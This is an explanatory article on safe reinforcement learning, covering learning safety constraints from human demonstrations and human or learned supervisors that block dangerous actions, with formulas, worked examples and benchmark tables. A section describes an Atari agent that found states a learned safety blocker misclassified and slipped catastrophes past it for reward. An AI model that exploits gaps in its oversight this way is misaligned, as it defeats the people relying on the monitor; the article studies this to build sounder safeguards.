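# Human demonstration and human supervision as safety methods for reinforcement learning

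## Reinforcement learning, unsafe exploration and the two roles of a human expert

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Researchers have used it to master board games, control robots and tune language models. Trial and error is dangerous when an error can injure someone or wreck the machine. One response is to have a human expert show the agent how to act safely, or watch it train and stop it before it does something dangerous. Either way, the aim is usually to learn a rule, in the form of a policy or a classifier, that keeps the agent safe without the expert. Researchers disagree about how much to trust such a rule.

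### States, actions and rewards

A wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and the direct route passes a staircase that leads down. We divide the floor into squares and time into steps. At each step $t$, the robot observes the state $s_t$ (the square it stands on), picks an action $a_t$ (move one square in some direction) and receives a reward $r_t$. The reward might be −1 for every step, to discourage delay, and +10 for reaching the door. The robot is then in a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats.

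The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

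$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the direct route takes four steps and a detour along the far wall takes eight. Without discounting, the total rewards are 10 − 4 = 6 for the direct route and 10 − 8 = 2 for the detour. Suppose also that the wheels slip at the top of the stairs on one in a hundred direct crossings, and never on the detour.

### Why the agent has to fall to learn about falling

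The agent knows none of this beforehand. A common family of methods, called model-free, never learns $P$ at all. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking $a$ in $s$, and after each step it shifts the estimate towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. The only new information in the formula is the reward the agent has received and the state it has reached, so the robot cannot distinguish rolling off the top stair from moving onto carpet until it has rolled off. An exploration rule such as ε-greedy, which picks a random action with small probability ε, will eventually make it do so.

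*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a harmful action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the consequences. A robot whose estimates come from a neural network may generalize from one staircase to the next, but it still has to fall down the first, often more than once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) discusses a method that learns a separate estimate of the probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a company bankruptcy, and notes that the agent must visit those states repeatedly before the estimate is useful.

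There are partial solutions to this problem. An agent that learns a model of $P$ can in principle foresee a fall, but it needs data to build the model, and gathering that data aggressively can do the same damage. Training in simulation lets the agent fall without real damage, as long as the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues object that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

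García and Fernández hold that in high-risk environments, only knowledge from outside the agent's own experience can prevent harm completely. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that depends on such knowledge. Somebody must first supply a cautious policy, built from a small amount of recorded data or from a simulator. The agent follows its own, more adventurous policy as long as the safety cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking its next action and then switching to the cautious policy, stays within a limit. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Wendl, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the agent within the limit in every training episode, assuming among other things that the cautious policy was safe to begin with.

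### Poor actions and catastrophic ones

Saunders and colleagues call an action "catastrophic" only if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Other errors need not be prevented, so a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian even once. They deliberately don't formalise the concept further, so that the overseer specifies the catastrophes case by case. In the room, the fall is catastrophic, while the eight-step detour is merely poor.

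An ordinary reward function does not make this distinction, because both kinds of error are just low rewards in the same sum. If the robot receives a penalty of size $K$ for falling, the direct route is worth about $6 - K/100$ and the detour is worth 2, so the detour is better only if $K$ exceeds roughly 400. With a penalty of 100, which looks severe beside a reward of 10, the best policy is still to risk the stairs.

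It also matters whether the agent has to be safe during training, after deployment, or both. García and Fernández's definition of safe RL allows all three, since it asks for respect for constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most of the methods they survey that alter the agent's objective aim for a safe final policy and tolerate harm during training, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a road. Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor performance during training, but no unsafe behaviour in any episode. Even an agent that meets this standard may have done so only because of a supervisor, and may not be safe without one.

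The wider literature uses "safe" even more loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a reward that matches the true objective, and a mechanism for human intervention. They consider a mechanism for human intervention mandatory in any real application but insufficient by itself.

### A limit on cost

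The usual way to keep safety out of the reward sum is the constrained MDP, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still places near the start of its chapter on safe RL. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which scores how far an action in a state violates a safety requirement, and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

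Designers no longer have to guess how many seconds saved are worth one broken robot, but they do have to choose $d$, which limits only the expected cost. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, then $J_c$ (again without the discount) is the probability of falling. A limit of 0.02 allows the robot to take the direct route every time and fall, on average, once in a hundred crossings. Under a limit of 0.005, the best compliant policy still takes that route half the time, at random, and only $d = 0$ keeps the robot away from the stairs entirely.

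Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a positive limit on average cost a soft constraint, since it permits very costly states as long as they are improbable. This makes it unsuitable for actions that are unacceptable even once. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest achievable cost, commonly zero. Researchers also use limits on the probability of exceeding a threshold, and limits that must hold at every step. But even a hard limit does not include the location of the stairs a robot must avoid. Unless someone supplies the cost function $c$, the agent has to learn it by incurring costs, which is the unsafe exploration that the limit was meant to prevent.

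For a staircase, supplying $c$ is easy because one can list the squares. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) contrasts such cases with driving, where the reward can be as simple as the time taken to reach the destination, but the cost function is much harder to write. It would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and everything else a careful driver avoids, take account of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and settle judgements on which people differ. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where a small gap between cars is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather but not at high speed in bad weather. An experienced driver keeps the right gap without being able to write down the formula, so it is natural to try to learn the rule from the driver's behaviour instead.

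### Demonstrating and supervising

An expert who demonstrates performs the task while software logs each state and the action taken in it. The simplest use of the log is behaviour cloning, which treats it as a set of labelled examples $D$ and trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state:

$$\min_\pi\; -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Someone steers the robot along the far wall fifty times, and the robot learns to follow the wall without ever going near the stairs. This learning uses no reward and requires no exploration. Other methods use the same demonstrations to infer what the expert was avoiding (inverse constraint learning), then let the agent optimise its reward within those constraints.

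A supervising expert lets the agent learn by trial and error but can intervene between the agent and its environment. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the expert can alter the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment, and the rewards the agent receives. Their example is a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the action, reports that the agent has not moved, and gives a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to try the step again, and it cannot tell whether the penalty came from the human or the environment. Saunders and colleagues later trained a classifier, the Blocker, to take over the human's blocking decisions in Atari games.

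The two roles yield different data because a demonstration covers the states the expert chooses to visit, while a blocking decision covers the states the learner reaches. This difference matters because of distribution shift, a gap between the states seen in training and those met later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, describes it as training on one distribution $p_0$ and deploying on another, $p^*$. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and is then used in an office, where it may also try to wash the pets. The shift is more dangerous because a model outside its training distribution is often both wrong and confident.

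In RL, the distribution of states can shift even when the environment stays the same, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. A clone that differs slightly from its expert drifts into states the expert never visited, where its mistakes may compound. For example, if the robot is pushed away from its wall and over to the staircase, fifty demonstrations of wall-following don't show it what to do there. A Blocker has a similar problem because the agent, as it learns, proposes actions in situations unlike those the person judged.

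### Early work

The idea of a program that learns from outside advice is older than most of RL. García and Fernández trace it to McCarthy's 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. By their account, Clouse and Utgoff in 1992 gave a human teacher an interface to an RL algorithm. The teacher watched and, when it seemed necessary, supplied an action, which the system treated as the correct one for that state. Maclin and Shavlik in 1996 let the teacher interrupt and type advice as if-then rules. Clouse in 1997 instead had the learner ask for help when its estimates for the available actions were close together. This signal was unreliable in mazes, where the true values are close together almost everywhere.

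Research on learning from human demonstrations developed in parallel. Sammut and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, modified a flight simulator to log the actions of human pilots, fed the logs to a program that induced a decision tree, and ran the tree as an autopilot. Three pilots each flew a simulated Cessna 150 through the same flight plan thirty times, according to the later paper *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, described the early clones, as controllers learned this way are called, as "brittle and difficult to understand". Isaac and Sammut (2003), in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, addressed these problems with a system that learned the pilot's goals as well as the control skill needed to reach them, and reported "robust, reusable and readable clones".

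In their 2015 survey of safe RL, García and Fernández treated both demonstrations and teacher advice as ways of bringing in outside knowledge. They asked what an agent that relies on demonstrations should do in a state for which none exists. Teacher advice was one possible answer, but the teacher may then have to monitor the agent constantly, which takes time and money.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* addressed the problem a year later under the heading of safe exploration. It says designers can often hard-code the avoidance of a few known disasters, as when a robot helicopter gains height automatically whenever it comes too near the ground. But an agent running a power grid could cause too many kinds of disaster for this to work. The paper suggests using demonstrations to build a baseline policy from which the agent may stray only a limited distance. It is less enthusiastic about having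 a human check risky actions, because there may be too many of them or they may come too fast. The agent must also already be a fair judge of which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the paper's example of a robot that experiments with quicker ways to mop and puts the mop into an electrical outlet.

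### What divides the field

Most of the disagreement since then is about generalisation, readability and expert time. The generalisation question is whether the learned rule holds in states the expert never covered. A robot that has learned to avoid one staircase might not avoid a ladder shaft, and the demonstrations or blocking decisions alone may not determine which rule it has learned.

A rule is readable if a person can inspect it before relying on it. Someone who reads "keep off the squares next to the stairs" can see that the rule doesn't cover the balcony. Nobody can find such a gap by looking at a neural network's weights, and even the decision trees of the 1990s, which were made of explicit tests, proved hard to follow.

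Expert time is the main constraint on these methods. Abel and colleagues wrote programs to stand in for the human in their experiments, because a real person would have faced a huge amount of work and slowed training badly. Covering more situations takes more of the expert's hours, so a method that generalises well from little input is very valuable. A method that only seems to generalise well is dangerous, because people will stop supervising it to save time.

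## The case for learning safety from demonstrations

Most people who do a job safely could not write down all the rules they follow. A guest making toast in a friend's kitchen avoids breaking the plates without being told to, and takes the same care when washing up. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to show what a household robot lacks. Its owner could try to list the constraints, but would easily forget the plates because a human helper doesn't need to be told about them. If the robot records the owner making toast, the recording reflects the rule whether or not anyone thought of it.

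People can demonstrate safe behavior without causing the harm the system must learn to avoid. A careful driver, for example, can supply years of evidence about avoiding pedestrians without hitting one. A demonstration also shows a safe way to act, whereas a robot that knows only that the stairs are off limits still has to find another way to the door.

Designers can use the recording either to give RL a safe starting policy or to infer a constraint that RL must respect.

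### Copying the expert before reinforcement learning

Behaviour cloning gives the robot a policy that already keeps away from the stairs, at least on the squares the expert visited. RL then starts from that policy instead of random movement, which skips the clumsiest and most dangerous part of training. Starting from the cloned policy also saves time, because the robot already reaches the door. Kim and colleagues clone the expert at the start of each training round, but only to reduce the amount of interaction their algorithm needs.

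Fine-tuning optimises the task reward, which doesn't include the expert's reasons for caution. Sooner or later the cloned robot will explore the direct route, which earns more reward and almost always ends well. Each successful crossing makes the robot more likely to take that route again. Unless the penalty for falling is large enough, the four extra steps the expert took for safety only lower the expected reward, so competent fine-tuning will tend to remove them. How quickly that happens depends on the reward and on how much the agent explores.

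One remedy is to tie the policy to the demonstrations throughout RL. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise reward, plus an entropy bonus that keeps the policy varied, under a limit on how far the policy may depart from the expert. In simplified form:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] \le \delta$$

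The algorithm sets a limit on the policy's behaviour cloning loss. It gives the loss more weight when the loss exceeds the limit and less when it is within the limit. The designer doesn't need to supply a cost function, and the agent doesn't estimate one.

The drawback is that $\delta$ measures difference from the expert rather than danger. Suppose the robot takes the direct route one time in ten and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ on the first square and zero on the other seven, for an average of about 0.013. A robot that only swerves round a rug could easily have a higher average loss. A tight limit therefore rules out harmless improvements along with dangerous ones, and a loose limit allows both.

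### Inferring what the expert avoided

The other approach is to recover the rule itself. If designers know the task reward, they can compute what a purely reward-seeking agent would do and compare that with what the expert did. If the expert passed up a more rewarding option, a rule probably prohibited it.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker route, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An agent that also sees an expert take the longer route can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing why.

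Inferring constraints from demonstrations requires knowing the reward. Inverse RL, a related technique, infers the reward from behaviour, but a long-standing problem is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Unknown constraints add more possible explanations, so algorithms that infer constraints usually treat the reward as given, as Liu and colleagues explain. Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing that", and that the "do this" part is usually easy to write down. However, a mistake in the reward can lead the algorithm to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. If the expert takes a longer route because the floor there is quieter, and the reward counts only steps, the algorithm will conclude that the shorter route is forbidden.

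A constraint can be useful for more tasks than a copied policy. For example, "don't break the plates" applies to both making toast and washing up, while a policy for making toast doesn't help with washing up.

### A shortcut that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. They assume that the expert favours rewarding routes without always picking the best one. If $\xi$ is a route, $R(\xi)$ its total reward and $C$ a set of constraints, then

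$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the routes that $C$ permits. The algorithm looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose shelves divide the robot's room into three parallel lanes, and the robot can change lanes only at either end. The expert steers it to the door ten times, using the middle lane every time.

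| Lane | Steps | Total reward | Probability with no constraint | Probability with the short lane closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stairs | 4 | 6 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 0.117 | 0.881 |
| Far wall | 8 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.119 |

Without constraints, the model predicts that the expert will use the short lane 87% of the time, but the expert never does. Closing that lane makes each demonstration 7.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 570 million times as probable. Closing the far lane instead would make all ten together only 1.17 times as probable. The algorithm cannot close the middle lane, because the expert used it, so it closes the short lane. In general, the best constraint is the one that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out any demonstration.

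The algorithm then searches for a second constraint. It needs a stopping rule, because forbidding everything the expert didn't do would make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time until the next one barely reduces the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Closing the short lane lowers the divergence by about 2.0, and closing the far lane as well would lower it by another 0.13. With the threshold of 0.1 from their own experiments, the algorithm would wrongly close the far lane too. A single demonstration along the far wall would prevent this mistake. Demonstrations down the middle lane, however many there are, would not show which of the three squares in the short lane is dangerous.

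Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found the constraints that affected the route but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make. They then learned a reward from walks across a floor divided into one-foot squares, added an obstacle, and recorded 16 volunteers walking round it. The algorithm marked enough of the obstacle's squares to make a collision unlikely, but it also marked three clear squares.

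The method needs a known reward, a model of what every action does, and a finite list of states and actions. It also needs flawless demonstrations, because a single demonstration that goes past the stairs would prevent the algorithm from ever forbidding that lane. The formula is exact only when the outcomes of actions are deterministic. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the approach to environments where outcomes are partly random.

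### Replacing the list with a neural network

Nobody can list every position of a walking robot's joints. Anwar and colleagues therefore replace the list of forbidden squares with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training repeats three steps:

1. In a simulator, train a policy by constrained RL to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the total of $1-\zeta$ close to zero.
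2. Run the policy and record what it does.
3. Adjust the network to raise $\zeta$ on the expert's state-action pairs and lower it on the policy's.

The adjustments cancel where the policy and the expert behave alike, so $\zeta$ falls only where the policy goes and the expert doesn't. In the three-lane room, the first policy takes the short lane, and the network learns to forbid it. The next policy mostly takes the middle lane, as the expert does, so little is left to correct. An extra term in the objective discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

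The policy in step 1 is meant to cross the lion's bridge, because this is how the algorithm discovers a tempting option that the expert refused. The method avoids harming people and machines only if this happens in a simulator where violations do no damage. Anwar and colleagues say that even a basic simulator is difficult to build for plants and their controllers, and suggest learning from logged data in that setting.

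Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that move backwards more easily than forwards. The robots were not allowed to cross a line behind the starting point, but the algorithm was not told about this constraint. Both robots learned to respect it and performed as well as the expert. They then applied the constraint learned with Ant to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. Both again matched the expert. The constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

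This is good evidence that a constraint can carry over to a new body and a new task, whereas a copied policy for controlling Ant's joints could not. However, the rule was about as simple as possible, and the researchers had to retrain the network on position alone for the point-shaped robot.

### Two players and many tasks

Kim and colleagues describe constraint inference as a game between a policy player and a constraint player, with one optimisation problem nested inside the other. In round $i$, the policy player takes the current constraint $c_i$ as given and maximises reward:

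$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le J_{c_i}(\pi_E)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The expert's own cost serves as the limit, so nobody has to choose a value for $d$. The constraint player then looks at all the policies so far and chooses, from a class $F$ of candidate constraints, the one that penalises them most heavily relative to the expert:

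$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c \in F} \sum_{j \le i} \big[J_c(\pi_j) - J_c(\pi_E)\big] - \Omega(c)$$

The term $\Omega$ keeps the choice from changing sharply between rounds. In practice, the constraint player can be a classifier trained to distinguish the policies' behaviour from the expert's. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such a classifier marks the states from which failure is unavoidable, a larger set than the failure states themselves.

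Kim and colleagues prove that, if $F$ contains the true constraint, at least one round produces a constraint under which a policy that optimises reward earns at least as much as the expert. They also prove that this policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The proof doesn't require the algorithm to find the true constraint, or the expert to be optimal. In a test with a simulated ant, they added random noise to the expert's actions. The learned constraint no longer matched the true one, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more.

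The guarantee covers only the task that the expert demonstrated. RL policies usually keep some randomness and so visit a wide range of states, which means the constraint player has an incentive to penalise every state the expert didn't visit. The resulting rule may do no harm on the original task but be useless on the next one. For example, a robot that has wrongly learned to avoid the far wall can still reach the door, but it can't fetch a parcel from the far lane.

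Kim and colleagues solve this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks and requiring one constraint to fit them all. Each task has its own policy player, and a single constraint player uses the pooled data. If one expert fetches a parcel from the far lane, that lane must be safe.

The test environment was a maze where the simulated ant could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the real maze, and the policies trained with it matched the experts' reward and safety. The experts were themselves RL policies, trained with the true constraint.

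The method assumes that the reward for every task is known and that the environment and constraint stay the same across tasks. Kim and colleagues contrast it with a method by Lindner and colleagues, also from 2023, that does not need the reward. That method treats all undemonstrated behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent only mix demonstrated trajectories. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted in this way may do very badly on a new task.

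### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, an algorithm from February 2026, is a compromise between forbidding unfamiliar states and leaving them open. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue that methods that judge whole trajectories can reject an entire trajectory because of one unfamiliar step, which makes the agent too cautious, or let a large reward outweigh serious doubt about a few steps. SafeQIL instead works on individual states, by changing the value estimates $Q(s,a)$ from which the agent learns its policy.

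A classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. For an unfamiliar state, the algorithm looks up the most similar demonstrated state and treats the value of the expert's action there as a ceiling. If the agent's value estimate for the unfamiliar state is above the ceiling, training lowers it. In unfamiliar states, training also replaces the task reward with the logarithm of the classifier's estimate, a penalty that grows as the state looks less familiar. In familiar states, the agent learns from the task reward as usual.

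In the three-lane room, the first square of the short lane is three steps from the door, so it is worth 7. If the most similar demonstrated square is the one beside it in the middle lane, which is worth 6, the ceiling is 6. Seen from the start, the short lane is then worth 5 and the middle lane 4. The ceiling has narrowed the gap, but the penalty has to make up the remaining difference. Papadopoulos and Vouros found something similar on a navigation task. When they removed parts of the algorithm one at a time, removing the penalty gave the highest cost, 45.0 compared with 34.2 for the complete algorithm.

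They tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments that score reward and safety cost separately. The agent had to reach goals among obstacles, circle inside a boundary, press buttons, or push an object. For each task, a person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. They compared SafeQIL with Anwar and colleagues' method (ICRL) in two configurations, a later variant that models uncertainty about the constraint (VICRL), an imitation method (SAC-GAIL), and SAC, a standard RL algorithm with no safety information. The table gives average reward, then average cost.

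| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| ICRL, first configuration | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, second configuration | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
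| SAC | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL cut cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, and it had a lower average cost than both ICRL configurations on every task. Papadopoulos and Vouros also conclude that it consistently reduces cost compared with VICRL, but their figures show this only on the goal task. VICRL's low costs on the button and push tasks came with much worse rewards. No method came close to the human, who beat SafeQIL on both reward and cost in three of the four tasks and had no violations in any.

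When the researchers used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations for the goal and push tasks, nearly every method balanced reward and safety less well. They suspect the demonstrator's habits changed between sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting actions for similar states. SafeQIL also requires an observable reward. It still explores by trial and error during training, so it too needs a simulator or an environment where safety violations are tolerable.

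### Inventing the violations

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) removes exploration from the constraint-learning stage. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone and generate the unsafe examples in a learned model of the environment. An earlier method, ICSDICE, also avoided exploration during training, but it relied on existing recordings that could include real violations.

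Part of CF-KKT comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution under a constraint. For a single decision with the constraint $c \le 0$, they are

$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0$$

If the expert could still gain reward by moving slightly in some direction, the constraint must be stopping the expert, who must be exactly at its edge ($c = 0$). Where the constraint isn't active, $\lambda$ is zero and the expert can't gain reward this way. CF-KKT trains a neural network for $c$ to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at every step of the demonstrations.

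This gives little information about states far from the expert's path, so the algorithm generates some. It first trains a model of the environment on the demonstrations. It then takes 24 consecutive steps, adds random changes to the expert's actions to make 64 alternative sequences, and runs each in the model from the same starting state. It sums the rewards for each alternative, adds an estimate of the final state's value, and compares the total with that of the expert's actions. If an alternative does better, the algorithm treats it as a violation and trains the network to give it a high cost.

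The justification is a short proof that assumes the expert is optimal and both the model and the value estimate are exact. If a sequence better than the expert's broke no constraint, the expert would have used it, so every better sequence must break one. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, and they tested how well the conclusion holds without them. On five simulated robots, at least 92% of the sequences that the algorithm selected contained a real violation. Looking several steps ahead was essential for some constraints. For HalfCheetah, which must not back up too far, none of the selected sequences broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

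Each part of the method offsets the other's errors. With only the invented violations, the network rejected every transition in a set of test recordings, including the safe ones. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five robots.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. On the five robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. In the best case, the average fell from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000-step episode to 2.8, and in the weakest from 83.0 to 54.3. "Without unsafe data" describes only how the method learns the constraint. In the robot experiments, the final policies also learned from recordings of poorer behaviour, some of it unsafe, after the learned constraint had filtered out the transitions it classed as violations.

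CF-KKT needs to know how the reward changes with each small change in state or action. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it, one four-legged robot's violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per episode. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations to 67.0, but that requires access to the true slope. The demonstrations also came from near-optimal computer programs. A human expert who overlooks a faster safe route breaks the assumption behind the proof, and the algorithm may then learn to forbid that route.

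## The case for human supervision during training

A constraint inferred from demonstrations is first properly tested when an agent explores under it, and in the harder benchmarks the agents kept breaking the expert's rule. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real staircase even the first fall can do damage, and the penalty comes only afterward. A person supervising at the controls can prevent that fall by stopping the robot at the top step.

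A human supervisor watches the agent as it trains and steps in to prevent accidents, as driving instructors and the safety drivers in experimental self-driving cars do. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues argued that preventing every accident in a complex real-world setting would require either human oversight or an equally reliable automatic overseer.

Supervisors have two other advantages over demonstrators. They don't need to be able to do the task themselves, only to see when something is about to go wrong. They also judge what the learner actually tries, and a robot that has just started to learn will often try the stairs.

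Human supervision prevents harm only if the person has time to react and some available action can still avert it. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction just beforehand is enough to prevent it. For example, a slow robot can still stop one square from the stairs. But a car can't stop once it has entered an icy bend too fast, so its supervisor would have to spot the mistake several seconds earlier.

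### Blocking in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues' scheme, Human Intervention RL, puts a person between the agent and its environment. At every step the person sees the state and the action the agent proposes. The person lets harmless actions through, but replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward. Software records each state, each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network, the Blocker, then learns from these records to predict the person's decisions. Once it accurately predicts decisions held back from its training, it replaces the person permanently.

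The researchers tried this on three Atari games. Since nothing that happens in a video game is truly unacceptable, they picked locally avoidable outcomes to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers supervised the first 4.5 hours, watching every frame of a slowed-down game. The Blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

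The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe defeats the Blocker's purpose, so it is much worse than blocking a harmless action, which wastes only a little time. Saunders and colleagues therefore start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it only until the agent can learn the game.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained with the scheme caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it had never overseen, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had first rewarded for entering the zone. So a rule learned from watching one agent can hold for another, at least when the rule is as simple as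 keeping a paddle off the bottom of the screen.

Road Runner was harder because a player can die in more varied ways. The death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that is still about a hundred deaths per million frames.

### How the agent got past an early Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. RL agents tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than they would on the unfamiliar second level. A good Blocker would make this impossible.

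Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker seemed to work because the death rate stayed low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, and the Blocker apparently did not detect the danger.

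The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to do this. It explored at random, and the Blocker prevented most deaths, but the few that got through earned more points, so training made those deaths more frequent. In effect, the agent had millions of frames in which to search for inputs that the Blocker would misclassify.

The researchers repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so a few mistakes by the supervisor had greatly raised the death rate. But the researchers discovered the problem only because the agent had died many times, which would be unacceptable if the deaths were real.

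### Blocking compared with punishment

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a severe penalty could replace blocking. A human at first blocked the agents from causing catastrophes, and afterwards the agents were penalized for catastrophes but no longer blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

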